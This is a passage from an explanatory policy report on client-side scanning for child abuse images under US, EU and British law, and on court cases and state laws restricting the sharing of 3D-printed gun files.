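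The best-known reply came in 2022 from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, the British officials who had earlier suggested silently adding investigators to conversations. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, which they offered as a contribution to the debate, not as government policy, they wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. They objected to treating online child abuse as a single problem, because an adult grooming a child, two offenders exchanging old images and teenagers sending pictures of themselves call for different measures, each with its own risks. They thought designers could control the danger of a growing list, for example by using only images that several independent child-protection groups had confirmed as illegal.

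The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and compiles hashes of them, puts more weight on the victims. Each new copy of an image harms the child in it again, sometimes decades after the abuse. The charity wants encrypted services to block known images before users can send them, and argues that this does not require anyone to read a message. Some campaigners thought that Apple's plan did too little. Writing for the SafeToNet Foundation, a child-safety charity, Fairbrother (2021) welcomed the plan in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Apple's Curate's Egg*, but complained that the system Apple had announced would still keep vital information about offenders from the police. The threshold that protected innocent users would also have prevented Apple from reporting someone with 20 known abuse images.

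The two sides disagree partly about facts. They dispute whether outsiders can verify that a secret list contains only abuse images. Apple's design allowed some checking, but the law lets so few people see the images that a complete public check is impossible. They also dispute whether lists expand to other material in practice. The record of server scanning is more useful on this question than Green Dam, because an authoritarian government hardly needs a precedent. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find child abuse images. The Counter Extremism Project, a private campaign group, later built a tool based on it with Farid's help, and by 2018 was using it to find extremist videos on YouTube. The technique therefore spread to other material, although on a public website and without a government order. There is no comparable evidence about private phones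 in a democracy, because no company has run such a system for long enough.

More evidence would not settle the rest of the disagreement. Levy and Robinson judge a scanner by how much harm it prevents and how much it reveals about innocent people, so they could accept a well-designed one that revealed almost nothing. Abelson and colleagues think it is wrong to search a private device without suspicion, even if the search finds nothing and nobody ever learns of it. A perfect hash and a list containing only what it was supposed to contain would remove most of the practical objections, but not this objection to the search itself.

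### Withdrawal and lawsuits

Apple postponed the system in September 2021, saying it would take more time to collect feedback and make improvements. Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing the design and for delaying the system after researchers attacked the hash. Apple released the Messages feature that December without the planned notifications to parents.

In December 2022 Apple abandoned the scanning plan. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," it told Wired. On the same day it announced Advanced Data Protection, the setting it later withdrew from Britain. For anyone who chose that setting, Apple also gave up the ability to scan on its servers.

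Apple explained itself more fully in August 2023, after a new campaign group, the Heat Initiative, asked it to reconsider. Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new weaknesses to exploit. Searching for one kind of content, he wrote, "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could lead to demands to search other encrypted services. Two years earlier, Apple had assured the public that its safeguards dealt with that danger. The company had come to agree with its critics about what governments would do with such a system once it existed, though Neuenschwander did not identify a flaw in the protocol.

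(NeuralHash itself is still on Apple's devices. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that a new version had appeared on Macs in early 2024, with very similar error rates. Apple has not said what it is for.)

The decision also led to lawsuits. In December 2024, a woman sued Apple in federal court in California. A relative had abused her when she was a small child and shared pictures of the abuse. She argued that Apple's products were defective because the company had announced a way to find such images and then failed to use it. She sued on behalf of a group of up to 2,680 victims, and the damages could exceed $1.2 billion. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, citing Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post or store.

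In February 2026 West Virginia became the first state to sue Apple over abuse images on iCloud. Its attorney general, JB McCuskey, brought the case under consumer protection law and accused the company of knowingly letting people store and share the images there. The state asked for damages and an order requiring Apple to adopt effective detection.

American law requires companies to report any CSAM they find, but not to look for it. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and does not apply to a company that searches its own service by choice. If a court ordered Apple to search, defendants could argue that the company was acting for the state and needed a warrant. A judge who agreed might exclude the pictures from the trial.

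## Scanning duties in European and British law

Apple could drop its scanning plan because no law required it to look for abuse images. In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a regulation that would let authorities order a messaging service to search its users' messages. Opponents call it "chat control". The regulation needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and they were still negotiating in early December 2026. Meanwhile, a separate, temporary law lets companies scan messages voluntarily.

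### The temporary exemption

A 2002 EU directive protects the confidentiality of communications, but it did not cover webmail, messaging apps or internet calls until 21 December 2020, when a new legal definition brought them in. Companies that had for years been checking messages for abuse images then needed an exemption to continue. The EU passed one in July 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

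The exemption allows scanning but does not require it. Companies can look for known images, new ones not yet on any list, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The preamble to the current version, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), acknowledges that this interferes with the privacy of every user. Companies should therefore choose the least intrusive technology available, analyse text only for patterns that point to abuse, and delete what they collect within 12 months of detecting a suspected case.

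### Detection orders

The Commission wanted to replace this voluntary arrangement with duties. Each service would first assess how people might misuse it and take steps to reduce the risk. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent agency for a detection order. The service would then have to search for known or new images for up to two years, or for grooming for up to one year. It would send its findings to a new EU Centre, which would discard obvious mistakes and pass the rest to the police. An order could also apply to an end-to-end encrypted service, which could comply only by checking messages on users' devices.

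The European Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. It accepted compulsory scanning orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval, and it excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. According to *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, an order would require reasonable suspicion of a crime, much like a search warrant.

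The governments took two years longer to agree. Seven countries in succession held the Council's rotating presidency without finding a majority. Denmark, the eighth, tried to revive compulsory scanning, including on encrypted services, but gave up when Germany and others opposed it. On 26 November 2025, the Council agreed on a text without detection orders (Pingen 2025, *CSAM Regulation*). The text kept the risk assessments, the EU Centre and orders to remove or block illegal material, and it made the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent.

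### The lapse of April 2026

Negotiations on the permanent law began that December. The Commission expected them to outlast the exemption, so it proposed a two-year extension. On 11 March 2026 Parliament agreed by 458 votes to 103, but attached limits, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*. The Council wanted the extension without changes, and talks broke down five days later. On 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption expired on 3 April.

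In July the Council sent Parliament its own version, which moved the bill to a second reading. At that stage Parliament can reject a text only with a majority of all its members, currently 361, so the 311 votes that defeated the extension in March would not have been enough. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, credits the bill's passage to a manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. Parliament voted on 9 July, and the governments approved the bill later that month.

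The new exemption, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, is valid until 3 April 2028. It covers services such as Outlook, Gmail and Instagram, according to Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026), but not end-to-end encrypted messages.

### The deadlock over the permanent law

Parliament wants compulsory scanning, although it is usually the stronger defender of privacy. The governments want to make scanning voluntary but let companies scan everyone.

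| | Must a service scan? | Whose messages? | What for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | Yes, if it receives an order | All users of the service, if necessary | Known images, new images, grooming |
| Council, 2026 | No | All users, if the service chooses | At least nine states want all three |
| Parliament, 2026 | Yes, if it receives an order | Specific suspects, with a judge's approval | Known images |

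France and Hungary insist that scanning cover grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Other states would accept scanning limited to known and new images, and some want it limited to known images. Italy, Poland and Austria were critical of any scanning by companies, according to leaked documents that Meister published in June in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026). Germany's government ruled out scanning without suspicion in 2025, but the leaked records show its negotiators supporting a broad voluntary scheme.

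Each side has serious objections to the other's plan. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, argues that courts would strike down any law permitting mass surveillance. The Council's own lawyers partly share this concern and have objected to general searches of private communications, even voluntary ones. The governments doubt that Parliament's plan would add much, because police who already have a suspect can get the person's data from the provider and search it themselves. The governments also worry that scanning only selected users would uncover fewer cases than companies find now.

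In September the Irish presidency proposed requiring companies to draw up a "search plan", apparently describing their technology and its safeguards against mistakes. Even the German delegation did not know exactly what the term meant, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). In that round of talks, negotiators agreed on the tasks of the EU Centre but not on private messages.

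In the spring, the institutions had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted content out of the law. But a leaked Irish proposal, dated 27 November, would remove the explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary scheme. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned that companies could then scan messages on users' phones. The proposal would permit client-side scanning without requiring it, so Signal could still refuse. However, the Council's text also sorts services by risk and puts extra duties on the riskiest. EDRi fears that regulators would automatically count a secure, private service as risky, which would make it harder to keep refusing.

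Child-protection groups fear another lapse more than an imperfect law. O’Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a prompt agreement. A coalition of children's rights groups wants a permanent legal basis that also covers grooming, since finding old images does not protect a child who is being groomed now. However, the campaigner and former MEP Breyer (2026) announced on 1 December, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

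The negotiators have scheduled what they hope will be the final round for 8 December 2026. If it fails, the temporary exemption will still apply until April 2028.

### Section 121 in Britain

Britain already has a power much like the one the Commission proposed. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse content in private messages as well as public posts. Ofcom must first obtain a report from an independent expert and consider the order necessary and proportionate. The Act makes no exception for end-to-end encryption. While the bill was before Parliament, WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather lose their British users than weaken their security.

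In September 2023 a minister, Stephen Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could use the power only where it was "technically feasible" and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Many people took this as a retreat, although the government said its policy had not changed. The phrase "technically feasible" is not in section 121, so it gives less protection than the accuracy standards, which are in the Act. Ministers must approve those standards on Ofcom's advice before anyone can accredit a product. Ofcom consulted on them in December 2024. Ofcom can also order a company to make its best efforts to develop suitable technology, so it could issue a notice even if no suitable product exists yet.

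The accreditation test measures how accurately a program distinguishes abuse from other content, but not whether the program is secure. A very accurate scanner could still give hackers a way into the phone, and Ofcom would have to address that risk when deciding whether an order was proportionate.

Ofcom's ordinary codes of practice recommend that many services match uploads against lists of known abuse images, but only for content that users share publicly. The Act does not allow the codes to recommend this kind of scanning for private messages, so Ofcom would have to use section 121 to require it there.

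### What voluntary scanning finds

The best European figures are in the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which covers the five companies that submitted data: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers. In 2024 Meta identified 1.5 million abuse images, videos and other items involving EU users. Microsoft found more than 5,800, Google 1,824 and LinkedIn one. Meta accounted for over 99% of the total, so a change at that company alone can greatly change the European statistics.

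Only two companies disclosed how much they had searched. LinkedIn checked about 24 million European images and videos and found one item. Microsoft checked 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000, or 2.7 in every million.

The companies measured their errors in different ways. Human reviewers at Google rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that hash matching had flagged, an error rate of 0.5%. Meta's rate of 0.12% is less informative because it counts a mistake only if the user appealed and won. Meta restored about 1,800 items after 76,900 appeals. Yubo's moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its software flagged as grooming, down from 20% a year earlier.

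American companies send their findings to NCMEC, which forwards them to the police in the relevant country. NCMEC received 950,817 reports concerning the EU in 2024, down from 1.34 million in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2022.

### How many reports concern a crime

Police find that many of these reports do not concern a crime, or do not contain enough information to investigate one:

- German federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged 106,353 of them, or 52%, relevant under German criminal law.
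- Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They confirmed abuse material in 852, or 20%, and classed 471, or 11%, as false positives.
- The Swiss federal police have put the criminally relevant share at about a fifth.
- Danish police opened 2,097 cases in 2024, a year in which they received 10,918 reports.

These shares are not error rates for the software, because a correct match can still produce a report that is useless to the police. The image may be legal in their country, the person's age may be unclear, or the account may no longer be traceable. Some reports concern teenagers who sent pictures of themselves, or people who shared a video because it outraged them. The countries also count different things. But the low shares mean that a million reports represent far fewer than a million offenders, and that companies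 passed on the private data of many people whom the police did not pursue.

The number of children that scanning helps to protect would be a better measure, but the Commission could not calculate it. EU countries reported identifying 22,473 child victims in 2024, but 19,344 of them were in Germany, whose figure includes abuse with no connection to the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports and found six, from 18,276 reports. Sweden recorded 14 convictions based on such reports in 2024, down from 95 in 2023 and 123 in 2022. The Commission still inferred that scanning had helped to identify "a significant number of victims". This is plausible, since one report can lead to a man who is abusing several children, but the statistics do not show how many victims scanning helped to identify.

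Police also need time to act on the reports they receive. In 2023 Sweden ran a national operation to work through reports it had set aside, some dating back to 2018.

### False alarms in a billion messages

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when nearly everything a program checks is harmless. Suppose a service checks a billion items, and 2.7 in every million are illegal, the rate at which Microsoft found abuse material. If image scanners detect 90% of the 2,700 illegal items, they will find 2,430.

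For known images, the Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching program, wrongly flags no more than one image in 50 billion. Apple cautiously assumed one in a million for its own hash. For new images, the Commission gives a rate of one in a thousand for a program from Thorn, an American child-protection organisation. For grooming, it cites research in which software classified 92% of conversations correctly, so the last row applies an assumed error rate of 8% to both harmless conversations and grooming.

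| Search | Harmless items wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images (PhotoDNA estimate) | 1 in 50 billion | 2,430 | Almost certainly none |
| Known images (Apple's assumption) | 1 in a million | 2,430 | 1,000 |
| New images | 1 in 1,000 | 2,430 | 1 million |
| Grooming | 8 in 100 | 2,484 | 80 million |

About one in 400 alarms from the new-image program would be correct. The true prevalence of new images and grooming is unknown, but even if grooming were a thousand times as common as the table assumes, 97% of grooming alarms would be false.

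The Commission's evaluation obscures this problem by describing Thorn's program as 99% precise, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flagged files that are illegal, whereas the false positive rate is the share of harmless files that are flagged. Both figures can be true only if about one file in ten is illegal, which might be the case in a test set but not in ordinary email. To be 99% precise in the example above, the program could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in 40 million.

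To avoid 80 million false alarms, companies would set the scanner to flag only the most suspicious conversations, so it would miss more grooming. Yubo's 87% success rate shows that this can work on an app where many users are young and grooming is probably more common, but it is weak evidence of how the same software would perform on everybody's email.

Human reviewers can remove most false alarms before they reach the police. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the million wrongly flagged images would take about 8,300 hours, or five people for a year, which a large company could afford. The loss of privacy is a worse problem than the expense, because software looking for unknown abuse images is likely to flag family beach photos and intimate pictures that teenagers have taken of themselves, which strangers would then look at.

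Even a scanner with a low error rate would raise many false alarms, because people send so many messages. Scientists noted in a 2024 open letter that WhatsApp users send 140 billion messages a day. If a program checked one in a hundred of those and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the messages it checked, it would raise 1.4 million false alarms a day.

The calculation supports treating known images separately, as Parliament does. But it assumes that nobody is trying to fool the scanner, and researchers have since forced false matches in PhotoDNA almost at will.

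### What happened when scanning stopped

During the first gap in the law, from December 2020 to August 2021, Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some others continued. According to NCMEC, reports concerning the EU fell by 58% in the first 18 weeks.

The fall shows how much the statistics depended on Facebook. Because reports count only what companies detect, they cannot show whether abuse of children rose or fell. Police records do not show this either. German police recorded about 39,000 cases involving child abuse images in 2021, more than twice as many as in 2020, even though the companies' reports had dropped for much of the year. But German crime statistics count cases when the police finish investigating them, so many of those cases had probably begun earlier.

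The gap from April to July 2026 is a weaker test. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, had expressed grave concern about its effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. But Meister, citing a public statement by Google, reports that large companies went on scanning without the exemption, a practice he considers illegal. If companies barely changed their scanning, the number of reports cannot show what would happen if they stopped.

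In December 2023 Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger. EU-related reports from chat, messaging and email services fell 59%, from 831,700 in 2023 to 344,200 in 2024, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose 12%. NCMEC attributes part of the overall decline to encryption. Another part comes from a reporting change in 2024, when NCMEC began letting companies combine many reports about the same viral image or video into one.

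The loss also varied by country. NCMEC's reports to France fell by half, while those to Germany rose by 14%. Police in some countries must have lost leads, and a few of those would probably have pointed to a child in danger. The number of such leads depends on what the missing reports contained. Losing 100,000 copies of one notorious video would matter much less to investigators than losing 100 conversations between an adult and a child.

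A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Grooming may well have become more common, but the United States also began requiring companies to report it in 2024.

### Where offenders go

Opponents of scanning often argue that offenders will move to another service. Some offenders already use services that no detection order would reach, such as dark-web forums whose operators will not install a scanner. The Internet Watch Foundation found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted on one such forum in a month, of which over 3,000 showed criminal abuse. Hash matching would also miss new AI-generated images.

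But many offenders stay on ordinary apps, even those that scan openly, as Facebook's reports show. In a survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, people who had searched for abuse material on the dark web also named Telegram and WhatsApp among the apps they used. Groomers have a particular reason to stay on ordinary apps, because children use them.

It is uncertain how a scanning law would affect offenders' behaviour. Reports from social media rose only slightly after Messenger adopted encryption, which suggests that few offenders moved to services where companies could still see them. They had no reason to, since encryption made Messenger safer for them. A law that compelled scanning would give them a reason to leave the services it covered, but no European country has tried one on private messages. Such a law would probably push more careful offenders towards services outside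 its reach and, for a time, catch careless ones who trade old images.

Targeted investigations can reach some of the people that scanning misses. In March 2025 German and Dutch police shut down Kidflix, a dark-web video platform with about 1.8 million users, after an investigation that began in 2022. Europol said that police in more than 35 countries had identified 1,393 suspects, arrested 79 of them and protected 39 children. The investigation did not require scanning ordinary people's messages, but it was slow, and the suspects made up less than 0.1% of the platform's users.

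The two methods can work together, because the police often first learn of a suspect from a company's report. But more reports help only if investigators have the staff to follow them up. Between 2022 and 2024, reports to Danish police rose by 44%, while the number of cases they opened fell by 15%.

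## Bans on sharing gun designs for 3D printers

In most of the United States, anyone may own a computer file for making a gun, whereas possessing the images that scanners look for is a crime almost everywhere. Federal law also lets people make a gun without a serial number at home for their own use. The government first tried to restrict gun files through export law.

### The Liberator

Defense Distributed, a Texas group co-founded by the law student Cody Wilson, began posting files for gun parts in 2012. On 5 May 2013 it released files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Anyone with a 3D printer, which builds objects from digital designs, could make one. The same printers make toys, jewellery and artificial limbs. The pistol had no serial number, so police who recovered one could not trace it to a buyer.

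On 8 May the State Department told Wilson to take down the Liberator files and nine others, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. The department said they might contain technical data on weapons covered by the US Munitions List, which had also covered encryption until 1996. Putting the files where foreigners could download them counted as an export. In nearly forty years of these controls, the department had never acted against anyone for posting files online. But a violation could bring a fine of more than a million dollars and up to 20 years in prison, and Wilson complied.

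People had already downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times. The ABA Journal reported that copies were also on websites abroad, and three years later they were still on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. The order therefore came too late to control the files, but the immediate danger was smaller than the number of downloads suggests. The world had only an estimated 30,000 3D printers in 2012, according to Lieb (2026) of the Associated Press, so most people who downloaded the files could not have printed anything. There are now more than 3 million printers, and some cost a few hundred dollars.

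### The first lawsuit

Defense Distributed asked the State Department whether its files were subject to export control, and the department took nearly two years to answer. It decided that six of the original files were, according to the legal website Lawfare. In 2015 the group and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation, sued. They argued that requiring permission to publish the files violated the First Amendment, and asked for an order letting them post files while the case continued.

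The government replied that people could modify the designs to make guns that metal detectors would miss. It also feared that terrorists, guerrillas and embargoed countries would use the files. Its case concerned only foreigners, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court's majority opinion, *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (Davis, 2016), noted that sharing the files solely among American citizens would be legal.

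The court refused the order by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. It compared the harm from each possible mistake. If the judges refused the order and the group later won, its rights would have suffered only for a time. If they granted it and the government later won, any files posted in the meantime would stay on foreign websites for good. The group called this absurd, since the Liberator was already available. The majority answered that the group had new files waiting, including some for a computer-controlled milling machine that it sold. (The State Department did not restrict exports of the machine or its manual.)

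The dissenting judge, Edith Jones, accused her colleagues of overlooking a threat to free speech. She thought the files posed no immediate danger, because many were already online and the world was "awash with small arms". The majority replied that the world was "not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable firearms anywhere". That was a fair answer about unpublished files. But almost anything posted online stays there, so the same reasoning would let the government win the preliminary stage of nearly any dispute over publishing a file by citing national security.

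### From the State Department to Commerce

In April 2018 the State Department reversed its position and reached a tentative settlement with Defense Distributed. It agreed to propose removing the files from the Munitions List, to allow their distribution in the meantime, and to send the group a letter approving them for unlimited release. The proposal, published in May, did not specifically mention printed guns. Lawfare reported that the settlement became public on 10 July, the day after the deadline for public comments.

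Eight states sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in Seattle, blocked the release. In November 2019 the court ruled that the department had acted arbitrarily and broken the required procedure, according to its later order in a second lawsuit, *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020). In January 2020 the government issued final rules that moved most ordinary guns, and the files for making them, to the Commerce Department's control. Commerce had planned no special treatment for gun files, but after public objections it excluded printer-ready files from its exemption for published information.

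Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the day the rules came out. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General argued that loopholes would leave Commerce unable to regulate printed guns "in any meaningful way". The Seattle court blocked the transfer of the files three days before it was due to take effect.

In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit overturned that decision, again by two votes to one. *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Nelson, 2021) held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing either department's decision. (This is Ryan Nelson, not the Thomas Nelson who dissented in Bernstein's encryption case.) The court therefore did not decide whether the files were speech or whether the new rule would work.

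The transfer took effect on 26 May 2021. An exporter now needs a Commerce licence before posting a file that software can turn, with little or no further work, into machine instructions for a complete gun or its frame or receiver, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021). The frame or receiver is the main part of a gun and the only part that federal law treats as a firearm. The rule does not cover files for other parts, or designs that need substantial work before a machine can use them.

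Because of the controls, Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses files to anyone outside the United States. The controls did not remove the copies on foreign sites, and they had little effect on designers in other countries.

### New Jersey's ban

Export law also does not apply when someone in Texas sends a file to someone in New Jersey. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for the state's residents. The group took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed now also refuses to provide files to most people in New Jersey.

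Its lawsuit over the ban moved between courts in Texas and New Jersey for years. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey. Lawyers had relied largely on the encryption cases of the 1990s to argue that all computer code is speech, and the judges rejected that argument.

In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit treated source code as protected from the start and considered its function only when asking how far the government could regulate it. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, considers function first. Anyone who claims First Amendment protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Code that only performs a task gets no First Amendment protection, so the state does not have to justify restricting it.

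Krause also rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score, because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can do something that expresses nothing. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, Krause noted that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach someone how to do it, but the First Amendment does not protect the robbery. Courts have similarly treated aeronautical charts as products, like compasses, even though the charts contain information.

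The Ninth Circuit's withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein* is closer to the new test, because it relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to communicate. In a third precedent, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated code for unlocking DVDs as speech when programmers shared it with one another, but still upheld a law against distributing it because the law targeted what the code did.

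Under the Third Circuit's test, a judge looks at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it expresses. Defense Distributed's complaint provided little of this information. It listed types of file and asserted that each had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but did not explain what any file communicated or which ones the law banned. Some of the files, such as text files about federal gun law, were plainly legal. The trial judge had offered the group a chance to add details, and it had declined.

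The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are protected. It acknowledged that such files do not fit neatly into either source code or object code. Under its test, a design that engineers study and alter is probably more likely to be protected than a list of commands for a printer. A plaintiff who explained how people use such designs would have a better chance than Defense Distributed did.

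Both sides have described the result as more favorable to them than it was. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from the legal arm of a gun control group, treats an open question as settled. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the loss largely to legal technicalities, but the court's rejection of blanket protection for code was a substantial defeat that could affect software unrelated to guns. The court cited laws against computer viruses to show why code cannot have such protection.

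The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expression. They argue that the appeals courts now disagree (Defense Distributed, 2026). In September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). One justice's interest can be enough to prompt such a request, so it does not mean the Court will take the case.

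### The state laws of 2026

Six states passed laws on printed or untraceable guns in the first half of 2026. The descriptions below come from States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*.

| State | What the new law restricts |
|---|---|
| Maine | Selling guns without serial numbers; home-made guns must have one |
| Washington | Using 3D printers or milling machines to make certain guns and conversion devices; the files for making them |
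| Virginia | Making, selling or possessing guns without serial numbers, including unfinished frames |
| Colorado | Using 3D printers to make guns, unfinished parts, large magazines and rapid-fire devices |
| New Jersey | Possessing files for printing guns without a licence |
| New York | Selling 3D printers that cannot block gun parts, if blocking proves feasible |

New Jersey's law goes furthest in restricting information. The 2018 ban covered people who distributed the files, but the new one also covers anyone who downloads a design out of curiosity and never prints it. Police cannot see what is on a private computer, so they will probably use the law mainly against people they are already investigating. It could let them act when they find a printer and designs but no finished gun. It also criminalizes collectors and hobbyists who have the designs but no plan to hurt anyone.

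Supporters of the bans say that acting after a shooting is too late. Monisha Henley of Everytown for Gun Safety argues that lawmakers should "focus on the source" as well as the symptoms. William Sack of the Second Amendment Foundation replies that the criminal is the problem, not the gun, and wants tougher enforcement of laws against violence. Everytown Research's *Printing Violence* also asks social media companies to moderate posts that promote or distribute gun designs. A few large companies are easier to regulate than thousands of anonymous users, but they cannot remove a file that someone sends through an encrypted app or carries on a memory stick.

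### What the trace figures count

When American police recover a gun, they can ask the federal firearms bureau, ATF, to trace it. ATF normally uses the serial number to find the first buyer. Police submitted about 1,600 suspected privately made firearms for tracing in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023.

These figures combine 3D-printed guns with guns that people assembled from kits or finished with ordinary tools, so they do not show how many were printed. Police may not know how someone made a gun, particularly if it combines printed and factory parts. Part of the rise also reflects increased reporting. Tracing a gun without a serial number seldom identifies a buyer, so police had little reason to submit one until ATF and local forces began to take the problem seriously.

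The number of traces is also a poor measure of violence. From 2017 to 2023, police submitted about 92,700 suspected privately made guns for tracing. ATF linked 1,692 of them to homicide-related offences and 4,106 to other violent crimes, together about 6% of the total. Police may have seized many of the others when arresting people for illegal possession or drug offences. Some of those people would have used the guns later, but the data cannot show how many.

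Police in about 20 American cities recovered roughly 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to figures collected by Everytown. The true rise may be smaller, because Everytown is a campaign group that chose to gather these numbers, and officers have become better at recognising printed parts. The figures still suggest that printed guns have spread beyond a few enthusiasts but remain a small part of American gun crime.

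### Who has used printed guns

In October 2019 a far-right gunman tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, where about 50 people were observing Yom Kippur. He carried several home-made guns, some with printed parts, and had written that he wanted to prove improvised weapons worked. The door held and his guns repeatedly jammed, but he killed two people nearby. Germany's strict gun laws did not stop him from arming himself, but they may have saved lives, because he could have killed many more people with reliable factory-made guns. His guns were mostly metal, so the attack is weaker evidence about 3D printing than about home-made weapons in general.

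After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, resistance fighters printed a semi-automatic gun from plans that a designer in Europe had released the year before. The gun was useful early in the conflict, when they had few weapons, but they later relied more on captured and conventional arms. American export rules could hardly have prevented this, since neither the designer nor the fighters were in the United States. A ban on the design would also have applied to both terrorists and people resisting a military government.

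Police say the gun used to kill Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan in December 2024 was probably 3D-printed. Most American adults can buy a conventional gun, so the main attraction of a printed one for a planned killing is that no shop has a record of the sale. New York already had strict gun laws, but a person can print a gun in another state and bring it into New York. Police identified a suspect after people recognised him from photographs, not by tracing the gun.

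In all three cases the users had time and a strong motive, and the designs were available from many places, so a law against sharing files had little chance of stopping them. Such a law is more likely to deter people who would print a gun only if it were easy. In Maryland, police said that two high school students who had taken guns to school had a 3D printer and several guns at home. Teenagers like these cannot lawfully buy a handgun from a shop, and some might give up if a search no longer turned up a working design. No study has measured how many people the file bans have deterred.

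One skilled dealer can supply many customers who could not make a gun themselves. Law enforcement officials linked an alleged ghost gun dealer in New York to at least eight shootings in New Jersey. Police can pursue such a dealer for illegal sales without controlling who may read a design file.

### Rules on kits

For years the easiest way to make an untraceable gun was to buy a kit. Companies sold nearly complete frames and receivers, often with all the other parts, and argued that these were not yet firearms, so buyers avoided the background check that a shop must run. According to ATF, home gun-making grew because the internet provided instructions and a marketplace, strong plastics replaced metal in many parts, and the tools became smaller and cheaper.

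In 2022, ATF changed its definition to cover an incomplete frame or receiver that someone can "readily" finish, according to the rule quoted in its *Does an unfinished frame or receiver that the seller/transferor packages*. The rule also treats some complete kits as firearms. Sellers of these products needed a licence and had to add serial numbers, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds. People could still build guns at home for themselves.

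Kit makers and gun owners challenged the rule, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The challengers argued that a box of parts is not a weapon. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that people call a flat-packed table a table before assembling it. He also described a person who built a working gun in 21 minutes from a kit they had never seen before. The Court held only that the rule was valid for at least some products, and left open how much work a kit can require before it stops being a firearm.

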